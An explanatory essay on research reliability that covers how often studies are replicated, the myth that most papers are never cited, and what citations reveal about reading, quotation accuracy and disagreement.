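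Two other medical studies fall between these results. Gonçalves da Costa and colleagues cite a review which found that 52 per cent of highly cited psychiatry studies had been retested. *Reproducibility of clinical research in critical care* counted treatments instead of papers, and found that researchers had retested 66 of 158 intensive-care practices (42 per cent) in new patients. *Reproducibility of Published Randomized Controlled Trial Results in Cardiovascular Surgery*, a plan for a similar review of heart surgery, reports that 56 per cent of those retested intensive-care practices had effects inconsistent with the original study.

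### Claims that rest on one paper

All these studies counted a paper or treatment as replicated if someone had retested its main result. But a paper may contain many findings, and the share replicated is much lower when each finding is counted separately.

*Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results* (Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2019) examined 51,292 claims about drugs and genes, which database curators had collected from 3,363 articles. A typical claim is that a particular chemical lowers the activity of a particular gene. Of the claims in the sample, 89 per cent had support from only one paper, 8 per cent from two, and 3 per cent from more than two.

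A claim with only one supporting paper may also have been tested in a second paper that reported the opposite effect. The database has opposing results for 3,154 claims. Even if none of these had a second supporting paper, at most 17 per cent of all claims in the database would have been reported in more than one article. Some of these repeated reports are also less independent because the papers share authors. Two papers on the same claim agreed 99 per cent of the time when they had authors in common, compared with 89 per cent when they came from separate teams.

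Danchev and colleagues could also test the claims that nobody had followed up, because a separate project had used robots to measure how thousands of compounds affect gene activity in cells. Where effects were consistent across the robots' experiments, claims from a single paper had the right direction about 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. For claims that later gained strong support, the first paper alone was right 72 per cent of the time. Danchev and colleagues suspect that many single-paper claims arose by chance, and that laboratories that tried and failed to repeat them did not publish their results.

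If so, success rates based on findings that several teams have studied will overstate how reliable the rest are. But these claims are an extreme case, because one experiment can measure the activity of many genes at once, and the researchers may have cared about only a few.

The share of psychology findings that have ever been replicated is probably also low. Röseler, Wallrich and Azevedo (2026), in *Keeping track of replications and reproductions with the FORRT Replication Database*, estimate that the replicability of over 95 per cent of psychological research is unknown. This is consistent with Hardwicke and colleagues' estimate that about 5 per cent of articles claim to include a replication. Those replications could cover one article in twenty only if most of them concerned different originals. FORRT's newer database holds over 2,100 pairs of originals and replications, according to Research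 on Research Institute's *Did you know this study was replicated?*. Readers can use the database to check whether a given study has a replication, but it cannot show what share of all studies have one, because it lists only those that do.

| Originals | What counted | Share with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 70 economics papers, 2010 (Berry and colleagues) | Any result bearing directly on the original | 29% |
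| The same 70 papers | The above, plus robustness tests and extensions | 60% |
| 1,138 development economics papers, 2000–2015 (Sukhtankar) | Mostly self-described replications, including working papers | 6.2% |
| 45 clinical studies with over 1,000 citations (Ioannidis) | Comparable or better studies of the same question | 76% |
| 89 clinical studies with over 2,000 citations (Gonçalves da Costa and colleagues) | Same patients, treatment, comparison and outcome | 27% |
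| 158 intensive-care practices (*Reproducibility of clinical research in critical care*) | A new trial of the same practice | 42% |
| 51,292 drug–gene claims (Danchev and colleagues) | A second supporting paper | 11% |

### Whether the right findings are checked

A low replication rate would matter less if researchers checked the findings that others rely on and skipped the ones everybody ignores. Hamermesh (2016), in *Replication in Labor Economics*, argues that this is roughly what happens. He classified more than 3,000 articles that cited ten of the most cited empirical papers in labour economics from the early 1990s, one of them his own. Only 0.6 per cent of the articles reused at least some of the original data to replicate the result, and another 1.5 per cent applied the same method to different data. Still, all ten papers had at least one such follow-up, and seven had five or more.

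Hamermesh then looked at the five least cited labour papers from the same journals. None of the 111 articles citing them repeated the work in either way. He concluded that such papers "die" from neglect, not because a replication refutes them, and that little is lost by leaving them alone. On this view, the market for research already directs replication where it is useful. He also thinks the most valuable test of an economic idea uses data from another country or period, since an idea about human behaviour should hold in more than one place.

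Other evidence from economics supports his description. In Berry and colleagues' sample, every paper with more than 100 citations in the Web of Science database had a replication. Sukhtankar also found that replicators favour highly cited papers, and remarked that by this measure they were choosing the "right" ones.

Much of the advantage of highly cited papers could come from having more people working on related questions, even if nobody picks out important papers to check. A paper with 100 citations in the Web of Science would have about 53 among the journals that Berry and colleagues coded. If each citing paper had the same 3.4 per cent chance of being a replication, the probability of at least one would be 84 per cent. If articles citing Hamermesh's five neglected papers had repeated the work at the 2.1 per cent rate he found for the famous ones, there would still be about a one in ten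 chance of finding no repeats among 111 such articles.

Convenience also affects which papers are replicated. Sukhtankar noticed that econometricians demonstrating a new statistical method seem to pick a recent paper from the *American Economic Review* that suits their purpose. Randomised trials in his sample had fewer citations on average than other papers but were about twice as likely to be replicated, possibly because their funders often require data sharing. In Ioannidis's study, citations seem to have made no difference. He compared his highly cited studies with others from the same journals and years, which had a median of 157 citations. Of the 38 less cited studies that reported a benefit, 30 (79 per cent) had been retested, compared with 76 per cent of the highly cited ones. Even the less cited studies had appeared in leading medical journals, so they do not represent medical research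 in general.

A larger problem with the argument that checks go where they matter is that unreplicated papers receive most of the citations. Multiplying Sukhtankar's average citation counts by the number of papers gives about 59,000 citations for the 71 replicated papers and 247,000 for the other 1,067. So about four in five citations went to papers for which he found no replication, even though those papers were cited less on average than the replicated ones.

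Replications guided by citations also tend to come late. In the visualisation studies, the median gap between original and replication was 7.5 years. *How Much Should We Spend on Scientific Replication?* (Institute for Progress, 2025) reports that by its sixth year an average biomedical paper has received almost half the citations it ever will. The institute estimated the value of the wasted research a replication would prevent and compared it with the value of spending the same money on new studies. For a fairly influential paper with a 20 per cent chance of being unreliable, a replication was worth 36 per cent more than new research if done three years after publication, but 29 per cent less if done after six.

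The same model partly supports Hamermesh. Replicating an ordinary biomedical paper, with an expected 50 citations over 15 years, returned only 16 per cent as much as new research, and replication was worth its cost for only about 5 to 10 per cent of papers funded by the US National Institutes of Health. But the model measures only savings in research spending, so it leaves out patients who receive a useless treatment. It also favours replicating recent papers that are likely to become influential and are already under some suspicion. Citation counts are a poor guide to which papers are under suspicion, and they identify influential papers only after many researchers have used those papers.

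### What researchers believe about their own field

Researchers who know a paper well often think someone has replicated it. Berry and colleagues surveyed authors who had cited one of the 70 papers, and almost three quarters of the 58 who replied believed the paper they had cited had at least one published replication. The median estimate was two replications. The coders had found replications for only 29 per cent of the 70 papers.

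The comparison exaggerates the error, because more than half of the 226 authors invited had written something that the team coded as a replication or an extension. They were more likely than most to be thinking of a paper with some follow-up. The respondents were also unsure of their answers, rating their confidence at 35 on a scale from 0 to 100. As Berry and colleagues note, when the true number is zero, as it often is, a wrong guess can only be too high.

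The researchers who wrote the 70 original papers answered more accurately when they felt certain. Eight were sure that replications of their paper had been published, and the coders had found a replication or an extension in every case. Another five were sure there were none, and the coders agreed about four. But 11 researchers, nearly half of those who reported their confidence, said they were guessing, and only one of them guessed that nobody had published a replication.

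## How many papers are never cited

The common claim that most academic papers, perhaps 90 per cent, are never cited is wrong for research as a whole. If it were true, few findings could have had a published later check, because anyone who publishes a replication or reanalysis will normally cite the original. The *uncited share* is the fraction of papers with no citation in a given database after a given number of years. No single figure is correct, because the share changes with the database, the number of years and what counts as a paper.

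### Where the 90 per cent came from

The figure appears at the start of an article on citation analysis that the information scientist Lokman Meho published in the magazine *Physics World* in 2007. Dahlia Remler, a professor of public affairs, looked for the research behind it, found none, and asked Meho. He replied that the magazine's editor had written the opening paragraph, apparently using a number from a lecture in Britain (Remler, *How Few Papers Ever Get Cited?*, Social Science Space, 2014). Meho thought the figure was about right for the humanities but not for other fields.

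The related claim that more than half of papers go uncited came from real data. Garfield (1998), in *I Had a Dream ... about Uncitedness*, blamed two news reports by David Hamilton in *Science*. Eugene Garfield had created the Science Citation Index, which records which papers cite which, and Hamilton's numbers came from the institute that ran it. In December 1990, Hamilton reported that 55 per cent of papers from 1981 to 1985 had received no citation within five years, and asked whether more than half of the scientific literature was "essentially worthless". His second report gave uncited rates for 1984 papers of 47.4 per cent in the sciences, 74.7 per cent in the social sciences and 98.0 per cent in the arts and humanities.

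David Pendlebury, the analyst who had produced these numbers, replied in a 1991 letter to *Science* that they were correct but covered everything the journals printed, including meeting abstracts, editorials, obituaries and letters. Such items made up about 27 per cent of the science index, 48 per cent of the social science index and 69 per cent of the arts and humanities index. Counting only articles lowered the uncited share to 22.4 per cent in the sciences and 48.0 per cent in the social sciences, but only to 93.1 per cent in the arts and humanities.

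Leaving out editorials and similar items cannot explain the whole fall in the uncited share in the sciences. Even if none of them were cited, about 28 per cent of the remaining items must have been uncited to produce the overall figure of 47.4 per cent. Short research notes may account for the rest, because Pendlebury did not class them as marginal but a count of articles alone would omit them.

The short window also raised the figures, because an article from 1984 had only until the end of 1988 to receive its first citation. *Eleven Years of BRACIS* (2026), a study of a Brazilian computing conference, found a lower uncited share among older papers. In May 2026, 128 of the 147 papers from 2025 and 41 of the 116 from 2024 had no citation on Google Scholar. Among papers at least three years old, the uncited share settled at around 12 per cent.

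The institute's database was also narrow, covering some 4,500 of nearly 74,000 periodicals. Leaving out obscure journals lowered the uncited share by removing many papers that nobody cites, but also raised it by removing any citations those journals contained. Phil Davis adds on The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing, that the index did not count citations in books, where much of the citing in the humanities takes place.

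Garfield had hoped that scholars would use his index to find criticism of a paper before repeating its errors, but they did not do so with Hamilton's reports. In *Myth busted*, Harzing (2025) found more than 365 articles citing the reports in the Web of Science database and read 20 of the most recent. Half of those 20 gave the impression that most research goes uncited. One article from 2025 cites Hamilton and Meho for the claim that about 90 per cent of papers are never cited, although Hamilton's figures covered five years at most. Only 127 articles cite Pendlebury's letter or Garfield's essay, and Harzing estimates that only about 40 of them describe the correction properly.

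### Estimates by field and database

Later counts from Web of Science, which includes Garfield's index, are much lower. *Uncited articles and their effect on the concentration of citations* (Kozlowski, Andersen and Larivière, 2023) reports that 11 per cent of papers from 2010 had no citations after ten years, excluding self-citations. According to Discover's *the sad world of uncited papers*, Richard Van Noorden, in a 2017 feature for *Nature*, put the uncited share of recent Web of Science papers below 10 per cent, and considered even that too high because the database misses citations in other journals, books and patents.

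The share of papers that go uncited varies widely by field. *The decline in the concentration of citations, 1900–2007* (Larivière, Gingras and Archambault, 2008) found that 12 per cent of medical papers from 2002 were still uncited after five years, compared with 27 per cent in the natural sciences and engineering and 32 per cent in the social sciences. Figures for single disciplines are harder to trace. *Citation Analysis of Computer Systems Papers* (2023) quotes 4 per cent for biomedicine, 8 per cent for chemistry and 11 per cent for physics, but credits them to Larivière and colleagues, whose preprint covers only four broad fields.

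The databases Scopus, Dimensions and OpenAlex index more publications than Web of Science and show more uncited work. *Zero Impact* (Nicolaisen and Frandsen, 2019) found that 26.1 million of the 73.4 million documents in Scopus, or 36 per cent, had no citations in December 2018. The share was lower for journal articles published between 1996 and 2015, ranging from 11 per cent in physics and astronomy to 33 per cent in the arts and humanities. The newest of those articles had been out for only three years.

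The most recent large count comes from *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (Huang and Xie, 2026), which used a 2025 copy of the OpenAlex database. Of 87.6 million papers with at least one reference in the database, 21.4 million, or 24 per cent, had never been cited. The count appears to include papers too new to have had much chance of being cited.

| Source | Papers | Time of count | Uncited share |
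|---|---|---|---|
| Pendlebury, reprinted by Garfield | Articles from 1984, the institute's indexes | End of 1988 | Sciences 22.4%, social sciences 48.0%, arts and humanities 93.1% |
| Larivière and colleagues | Papers from 2002, Web of Science | After five years, without first authors' self-citations | Medicine 12%, natural sciences and engineering 27%, social sciences 32% |
| Kozlowski and colleagues | Papers from 2010, Web of Science | After ten years, without self-citations | All fields 11% |
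| Nicolaisen and Frandsen | Articles from 1996–2015, Scopus | December 2018 | Physics 11%, medicine 18%, engineering 20%, social sciences 22%, arts and humanities 33% |
| Taylor | Articles from 2011, Dimensions | February 2023 | Physical and life sciences under 19%, humanities 60% |
| Huang and Xie | Papers with at least one reference, OpenAlex | 2025 | All fields 24% |

The Dimensions figures come from *Evaluating Open Access Advantages for Citations and Altmetrics (2011-21)* (Taylor, 2024), which covered 38.7 million articles. They are the best recent evidence that a large share of humanities articles remains uncited even after more than a decade. This is partly because humanities scholars tend to cite books. A literary scholar told Times Higher Education that others are much more likely to cite a monograph or book chapter than the article in which its idea first appeared.

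Ruchayskiy, the head of the company Prophy, reports in *Scientific Silence* that 53 per cent of the 172 million papers in its database have no citations. That is more than twice Huang and Xie's figure, most likely because they counted only papers with at least one reference, which excludes many editorials, notices and incomplete records.

OpenAlex also makes some cited papers look uncited. *OpenAlex* (2025), a review of the database, cites a comparison of 16.8 million recent publications, for which OpenAlex held 586 million references and Web of Science 725 million. If one of the missing references was the only citation a paper received, OpenAlex will list that paper as uncited. *Widespread reference missingness disparities in open scholarly metadata* found that the gaps are worse for articles in lower-impact journals and from less prestigious institutions. If these articles often cite other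 little-known work, many of the missing references will be to papers with few citations.

Within one field, whether a paper is cited can depend more on where it was published than on anything else. A reader of The Scholarly Kitchen checked citations to astronomy publications from 2007 about five years after they appeared, excluding errata and editorials. About 1 per cent of papers in a leading journal were uncited, compared with 15 per cent in a second-tier journal, 50 per cent in a conference series and 91 per cent of meeting abstracts. In computer science, *Citation Analysis of Computer Systems Papers* cites an estimate that 44.8 per cent of papers across the discipline are uncited after five years, compared with 1.5 per cent in its own set of systems conferences. Evidence from leading venues, where much of the research on replication also takes place, is therefore a poor guide to the rest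 of a field.

### Why the uncited share has fallen

Kozlowski and colleagues put the uncited share after ten years at 34 per cent for papers from 1980, three times the figure for 2010. Wallace, Larivière and Gingras (2008), in *Modeling a Century of Citation Distributions*, explain most of the long-run trend with a model in which chance decides which papers receive a citation. It assumes that a small, fixed fraction of all new references falls at random on the papers published in a given year:

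uncited share after two years = e^(−β × R ÷ A)

Here A is the number of papers published that year, R is the number of references in all papers published from then until two years later, and β is the fraction of those references that are distributed at random among that year's papers. Wallace and colleagues estimated β at about 0.014 in the natural sciences and engineering and 0.016 in medicine. With β held constant, the formula closely matches the real figures for most of a century, including those around the two world wars. Papers from just before each war were more likely to remain uncited because researchers published fewer papers during the war that could have cited them.

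In the formula, the share of papers that go uncited depends heavily on the length of reference lists. In 2005, about 40 per cent of papers in the natural sciences and engineering were uncited after two years. The formula predicts that the share would have been 63 per cent if later papers had contained half as many references, even with no change in the quality of the papers or how carefully people read them. The average list in these fields and in medicine almost doubled between 1980 and 2004. Across millions of papers, the totals look much as they would if authors chose references at random, though this doesn't prove that they do.

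Self-citation cannot be the main cause of the fall in the uncited share, because Kozlowski and colleagues found a clear decline with and without it. The growth of Web of Science cannot be the main cause either, because the share also fell in journals that the database had covered from the start. Easier searching and better indexing may have helped, but none of these studies measured their effect separately. Kozlowski and colleagues found that papers from Europe and Asia had become increasingly important because they supply many of the references to papers cited only once. Removing either region from the data therefore raises the uncited share.

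None of these causes requires anyone to check more findings. If authors lengthen their reference lists from 20 entries to 40 by adding background remarks, many papers will be cited for the first time without anyone testing their findings.

### Self-citations and papers with one or two citations

A citation by a paper's own author does not show that anybody else has noticed the work. Pendlebury told Hamilton that self-citations made up between 5 and 20 per cent of all citations. Kozlowski and colleagues say that excluding them raises the uncited share substantially. Their figure of 11 per cent, which excludes self-citations, is therefore the better guide to how many papers other researchers ignore. Larivière and colleagues excluded only first authors' self-citations, so a paper cited only by one of its co-authors could still count as cited.

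Self-citation may partly explain why, in Huang and Xie's data, 39.0 per cent of papers with one author were uncited, compared with 14.5 per cent of those with ten or more. A paper with ten authors has ten people who may cite it in their later work. But large teams are also more common in fields where researchers cite more, and Huang and Xie's table does not separate the two explanations.

A paper that cites its authors' earlier work sometimes also tests it. Authors who build on their own result know the methods and have the data, so they are well placed to notice when it fails, but they also have the most to lose by reporting the failure.

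Papers with one or two citations have received less study than papers with none. Hamilton wrote that as many as 80 per cent of papers might never be cited more than once. He took the 45 per cent that were cited and assumed, from an older study, that 42 per cent of those would be cited again, which leaves about 19 per cent with more than one citation. His calculation includes the letters and abstracts that Pendlebury later removed. A reader of Social Science Space who informally searched Web of Science, mainly for the physical sciences, reported much lower figures, with 12 to 20 per cent of articles uncited and 16 to 25 per cent having two citations or fewer. This suggests that few papers in those fields stop at one or two. Philosophy articles show a different pattern. Daily Nous' *Philosophy Has High Rate of Uncited Publications* describes a count in prestigious journals, where almost a fifth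 of articles had no citations and just over half had five or fewer.

A paper with two citations is hardly more likely to have been checked than a paper with none. Berry and colleagues found that 3.4 per cent of citing papers in economics were replications. At that rate, a paper with two citations would have a 6.7 per cent chance of being replicated at least once.

Uncited papers do not seem to be a separate class. Wallace and colleagues found that one smooth curve describes both papers with no citations and papers with a few. Golosovsky (2020), in *Uncited papers are not unread*, reached a similar conclusion from physics, economics and mathematics papers published in 1984. His model, in which citations arrive partly by chance, predicted the uncited share fairly well. This supports the view that many uncited papers were unlucky, but the paper has no data on reading, so the claim in its title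 needs other evidence.

### Influence that citations miss

Some publications have many readers and no citations. Harzing found that six of Hamilton's ten most read news items for *Science* had never been cited. News items don't report research findings, but a journal editor commenting on The Scholarly Kitchen described the same pattern in medicine, where a paper can influence practice without attracting citations. A physiotherapist might try an exercise from such a paper, see no improvement in any patient, and stop using it. Without a comparison group this would be only a weak check on the paper's findings, and no other reader would hear about it.

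Some results become so familiar that authors stop citing them. Economists write "Nash equilibrium" without a reference to John Nash's papers, and physicists use Newton's laws without citing Newton. Garfield called this the obliteration phenomenon, and *Hidden Citations Obscure True Impact in Science* (2023) calls the missing references "hidden citations". This hardly affects the share of papers that are never cited, because most such results were cited many times before they became common knowledge. But a paper's citation count can stop growing when the most work depends on its result.

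Other papers are recognised only after decades. Biologists took about thirty years to accept Gregor Mendel's work on heredity in plants. The bibliometrician Anthony van Raan named such papers "sleeping beauties". *Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science* (2015) reports that he described them by how long they sleep, how few citations they receive in that time, and how many they receive in the four years after waking. It also reports that the most extreme cases often become important outside their own discipline.

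"Never cited" can only mean "not cited yet", because some papers are recognized late, but these papers probably change the totals little. *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015) reports that a paper's chance of late recognition falls steeply the longer it goes with almost no citations. Demography may be an exception. Nicolaisen and Frandsen cite a study of that field in which the chance of a first citation did not decline with time.

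A late burst of citations doesn't necessarily mean that anyone has checked the paper's findings, either. *Influence Flowers of Academic Entities* (2019) traces citations to a physics paper that van Raan used in 2004 as his extreme example of a sleeping beauty. Since 2004, researchers in fields such as marketing and management science have cited the physics paper while looking for sleeping beauties in their own fields, which they can do without examining the physics.

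## What a citation shows about reading, use and testing

An author who cites a paper may have read, used or tested it, but authors also cite papers they have never opened. Several research projects have tried to measure how often each of these happens.

### Copied references and what authors say they know

The best-known evidence on whether authors read the papers they cite comes from copied misprints. In *Read before you cite!*, Simkin and Roychowdhury examined 4,300 citations to a famous physics paper from 1973. Of these, 196 contained a misprint, such as a wrong page number, but there were only 45 different misprints, and one appeared 78 times. Two authors are very unlikely to mistype a four-digit page number in the same way independently, so nearly all the repeats must come from authors copying an entry from another paper's reference list.

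For a first estimate, Simkin and Roychowdhury assumed that whoever made a misprint first had read the paper and that everyone who repeated it had not. This gives 45 ÷ 196, or 23 per cent readers. But some of the 45 probably made their new mistake while copying, so they also built a model. In it, each new author finds the reference in an earlier paper's list, reads the original with probability R and otherwise copies the entry. In both cases there is a small chance of a new misprint. This leads to

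R = (D ÷ T) × (N − T) ÷ (N − D)

where N is the number of citations, T the number of misprints and D the number of different misprints. The result is 22 per cent, or 17 per cent after allowing for the time misprints need to spread. Simkin and Roychowdhury summarised this as about 20 per cent.

Someone can copy a reference and still have read the paper. Simkin and Roychowdhury's method detects only the copying, because they counted as a reader anyone who consulted the original or another trusted source when writing the reference. They reply that, before the internet, copying an entry saved no effort for an author who had the original to hand, and that anyone who used a misprinted reference to look up the paper would have noticed the error. This reply is less convincing in the case of a physicist who had read a famous paper years earlier and needed only its page number.

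In *An introduction to the theory of citing*, Simkin and Roychowdhury also acknowledge that misprinted citations are not a representative sample, because a smaller share of them come from people who had read the cited paper. Other studies of copying give very different figures. *Stochastic modeling of citation slips* mentions one in which 23 per cent of citing papers repeated an error from a well-known book, and another in which six of seven papers had apparently copied a quotation second-hand. Its own conclusion, that most citations are copied, applies only to renowned papers.

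In a small survey reported in *A Probe into Causes of Non-citation Based on Survey Data* (2015), 11 per cent of authors said they sometimes took references from another paper's list without reading the papers cited. This figure does not measure how many citations are copied this way, and some respondents may have been too embarrassed to admit doing it.

*Status drives how we cite* (Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues, 2020) surveyed corresponding authors whose papers were published in 2015, and 9,380 of them answered questions about 17,154 references. The median respondent knew the cited paper "well", which the survey defined as knowing all its findings, data and methods and some of its limitations. No more than about a quarter of the answers were in the lowest category, familiarity with the main findings only.

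Teplitskiy and colleagues nevertheless write that researchers do not know many of their references beyond the abstract. Their figures support this for up to a quarter of references, though the true share is probably higher. The survey had no option for not having read the paper, it skipped references that respondents did not remember, and only 15 per cent of the authors contacted finished it. Even so, its results are hard to reconcile with the estimate that four out of five citing authors have not read what they cite. The two findings are easier to reconcile if many authors read a paper and then copied the reference.

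### Misquotation and invented references

Another way to test whether authors have read a paper carefully is to compare what they say about it with what it reports. Medical researchers have done this since the 1980s. They call a mismatch a quotation error, and usually count it as major if the cited paper does not support the claim at all. In one example, authors wrote confidently about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome, a brain disorder, but cited sources that never mentioned the condition.

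Jergas and Baethge (2015), in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, combined 28 such studies and estimated that 25.4 per cent of quotations contained an error and 11.9 per cent contained a major one. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 studies covering about 32,000 quotations and found lower rates of 16.9 per cent for all errors and 8.0 per cent for major ones.

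This does not mean that authors had become more careful. A paper often quotes the same source more than once, so dividing errors by references overstates the error rate. In the newer review, Baethge and Jergas estimated the number of quotations wherever a study had counted only references. When they applied the same correction to the original 28 studies, the error rate was 17.0 per cent. *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles* corrected for the same problem and arrived at 14.5 per cent.

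The correction may be too large. Studies that needed it had an average error rate of 12.7 per cent, compared with 21.5 per cent for studies that didn't. Either way, Baethge and Jergas found no sign of improvement since the 1980s.

The few figures from other fields are similar. *MyCites* describes a check of 306 citations in ecology, in which 7.2 per cent of the cited articles did not support the claim at all. *The Noisy Path from Source to Citation* (Chen, Teplitskiy and Jurgens, 2025) cites a check of 3,347 claims in leading psychology journals, in which about 19 per cent of the claims misrepresented earlier research or left out crucial nuances.

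Citation error rates are only a rough guide to whether authors read the papers they cite, because an author can describe a paper correctly from its abstract or misunderstand it after studying it closely. But in medicine, about one quotation in twelve attributes to a paper something it does not support, and these citations cannot count as using or testing the paper's finding.

Mistakes also spread from one citing paper to the next. Chen and colleagues used a language model to score how closely 13 million citing sentences matched the nearest claim in the cited paper. The match was worse when authors also cited an intermediate paper that had cited the original. When the intermediate paper reported the original less faithfully, later authors tended to do so too.

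Chen and colleagues describe a short letter from 1980, which reported that addiction was rare among hospital patients who received opioids and had no history of drug dependence. By 2017 it had been cited over 600 times, often as evidence that opioids were safe to prescribe more generally. Fewer than 20 per cent of the citations mentioned the crucial facts about the original setting. The letter may have been right about those hospital patients, but citing it for other patients did not test that finding.

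References invented by language models are the extreme case, since nobody can have read a paper that doesn't exist. An invented reference should not add to any real paper's citation count, unless a database wrongly matches it to a paper with a similar title. It would also make the misprint method less reliable, because two authors who use the same model could receive the same false reference without either copying the other. The studies that Baethge and Jergas reviewed examined quotations published between 1984 and 2022, before writing with these models became common, so their error rates cannot be used to estimate how many references are now invented.

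### How much cited papers influence the work

Authors often cite papers that had little effect on their research. *A simulation-based analysis of the impact of rhetorical citations in science* calls a citation rhetorical if it is meant to persuade readers or reviewers, whether or not the cited work influenced the author. In *A Probe into Causes of Non-citation Based on Survey Data*, 46 per cent of respondents said they would cite a paper because its author was popular. About a third said they would cite papers from a journal they hoped to publish in.

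Teplitskiy and colleagues asked authors how much each reference had influenced their research choices. Respondents rated the influence of 54 per cent of references as "minor" or "very minor". A minor influence might mean an extra sentence or two in the discussion, and a very minor one meant that the paper would have been much the same without the reference. Only 17.6 per cent of references had a major influence, for example by determining the theory or method or by motivating the whole project.

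The 54 per cent may be slightly too high for citations in general. Teplitskiy and colleagues chose many of the cited papers evenly across the range from least to most cited, so lightly cited papers made up a larger share of the survey than of all citations, and citations to them were less often influential. In their statistical model, the chance that a reference had a major influence was 6.2 per cent for a paper with one citation, 15.6 per cent for a paper with 1,000 and 20.6 per cent for a paper with 10,000.

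Timing explains part of the difference. Authors found 58 per cent of their references before the project or in its early stages, and the rest once the work was well under way. A paper an author finds while writing up cannot have shaped the study's design. Authors also knew the references they found late less well, by about one point on the five-point scale.

A paper can have a major influence on later work even if the later results don't depend on its finding being true. Borrowing the arithmetic test from the walking study, for example, could count as a major influence. The survey did not ask authors whether their results depended on the cited finding.

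Software can sort many more citations than a survey can, but it has the same limitation. Chen and colleagues describe a 2018 scheme with six categories: background, motivation, uses, extension, comparison or contrast, and future work. They combined two collections of hand-labelled citations, and 43 per cent of the 27,052 examples were background. Researchers built these collections to train software, so the proportion may not hold for the literature as a whole.

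Chen and colleagues then trained SciBERT, a language model for scientific text, to recognise background citations. It scored 0.81 on a scale where 1 would mean finding every background citation and labelling no others as background. But even a perfect classifier could not identify dependent use from these categories, because "Uses" covers borrowing a dataset or method as well as relying on a result.

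Citation categories do not always separate tests from other comparisons. According to *Investigating disagreement in the scientific literature* (Lamers, Boyack and colleagues, 2021), a 2015 system by Valenzuela, Ha and Etzioni for finding meaningful citations included disagreement in its "comparison" category.

### How often citations disagree

Citations that dispute a finding are much rarer than citations that use one. Catalini, Lacetera and Oettl (2015), in *The incidence and role of negative citations in science*, analysed 762,355 citations in *Journal of Immunology* articles from 1998 to 2007. Immunologists labelled 15,000 of them, and a program trained on these labels classified the rest. A citation counted as negative if it reported a failure to replicate, a disagreement, or an inconsistency with earlier results or theory, and 2.4 per cent did. In a smaller manual check of mathematics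 papers, the share was 1.7 per cent.

Lamers and colleagues found a rate almost eight times lower than the one in immunology. They searched 145 million citing sentences from Elsevier journals for words such as "controversy", "contradict" and "no consensus", some of them only alongside words such as "results" or "studies". Two people checked a sample of the sentences each search found, and the team kept the 23 searches for which at least 80 per cent of the sample expressed disagreement. These searches matched 0.31 per cent of all sentences. The rate was highest in the social sciences and humanities, at 0.61 per cent, and lowest in mathematics and computer science, at 0.06 per cent.

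Much of the gap comes from this strict selection. Catalini and colleagues print four examples of negative citations, and none would match any of the 23 searches. One of them reports findings that "differ from" those of an earlier team. Lamers and colleagues dropped searches for "differ" because they returned too many sentences unrelated to disagreement, so their figure is best read as a minimum.

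In another respect, their definition is too broad for counting tests, because it includes sentences that only report a dispute between other researchers. Up to two thirds of the matching sentences came from searches for forms of "controversy" and "debate", words that researchers can use without having new evidence.

Scite, a commercial service that classifies citations automatically, comes closer to identifying later checks of a claim, because it labels a citation "contrasting" only if the citing paper presents evidence against the cited claim. A sentence that merely calls a paper on vaccines and autism "now-discredited" is therefore classed as a "mentioning" citation. *Reply to Bakker et al* (Rife, Nicholson and colleagues, 2025) reports that Scite had found over 6.4 million contrasting citations by 2024, but does not give their share of all citations. Rife, Nicholson and their colleagues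 all have a financial interest in the service.

They were replying to critics who had found Scite's labels inaccurate. Those critics had counted any citation that noted a retraction as contrasting, so their test does not settle how well Scite applies its own definition. A citation can also be correctly labelled "contrasting" even if the citing paper did not test the original finding. In one of Scite's examples, the authors contrast their result with earlier brain-imaging studies done under different conditions.

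*Selective and deceptive citation in the construction of dueling consensuses*, which examined research on face masks, uses almost the opposite definition. It counts a citation as negative if it criticizes a study's methods or conclusions, but not if it only reports a conflicting result. A sentence saying that an earlier trial was too small would be negative by this definition, but Scite would classify it as "mentioning".

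| Source | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Catalini and colleagues | Failed replication, disagreement or inconsistency | 2.4% of citations in an immunology journal |
| Catalini and colleagues | The same, classified by hand | 1.7% of 2,860 citations in mathematics papers |
| Lamers and colleagues | Selected wordings that signal disagreement, including disputes between others | 0.31% of citing sentences across all fields |
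| Rife and colleagues | New evidence against the cited claim | 6.4 million citations in Scite, no share given |

None of these counts includes successful checks. A researcher who repeats an experiment and gets the same result will cite the original approvingly, as an author who has read only the abstract might. Berry and colleagues' figure for economics, 3.4 per cent of citing papers, includes checks with either outcome, which is one reason it cannot be compared directly with a rate of negative citations.

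Critics, like replicators, concentrate on prominent work. In immunology, Catalini and colleagues found that 7.1 per cent of the papers cited in one journal received at least one negative citation. These papers typically had more citations overall than the rest. The true share is probably higher, because the study did not count citations from other journals. Negative citations tended to come from researchers in the same discipline who had written papers with the original authors or their co-authors but worked more than 150 miles away. Catalini and colleagues suggest that criticising a local colleague in print may have unwelcome social consequences, and that people in the same place can raise problems in person.

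Researchers seldom dispute their own work. Lamers and colleagues found disagreement 2.4 times as often in citations to other people's papers as in self-citations.

Researchers may also cite a paper without criticising it even when its faults are public. *An analysis of retracted papers in Computer Science* covers 15 retracted papers, eight of which had manipulated data or images. Of the citations made to unsafe results in these papers after retraction, 83 per cent were positive and 5 per cent were negative. The sample is small, but it shows that a lack of negative citations is weak evidence that a finding is sound.

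### How a disputed claim came to look established

Evidence against a claim can be in print for years without affecting how most authors cite the claim. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, studied the belief that muscle fibres in patients with inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, produce beta amyloid, which then injures the fibres. Beta amyloid is a protein associated with Alzheimer's disease. Greenberg collected 242 papers that discussed the claim and traced the 675 citations between them.

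Four of the most influential papers reported experimental data supporting the claim. All four came from one laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data. Six other papers reported data that weakened or contradicted the claim. Three of the six came from independent laboratories, which had examined 35 patients in total. They found no affected muscle fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in each of the other seven. A typical biopsy section contains thousands of fibres. Of the 214 citations to these data, 94 per cent went to the four supportive papers and 6 per cent to the six critical ones.

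No later paper tried to refute the critical data, and most didn't mention them. Two of the six critical papers came from the same laboratory as the supportive ones, and that laboratory never cited one of them again, though it cited other experimental papers on beta amyloid 104 times.

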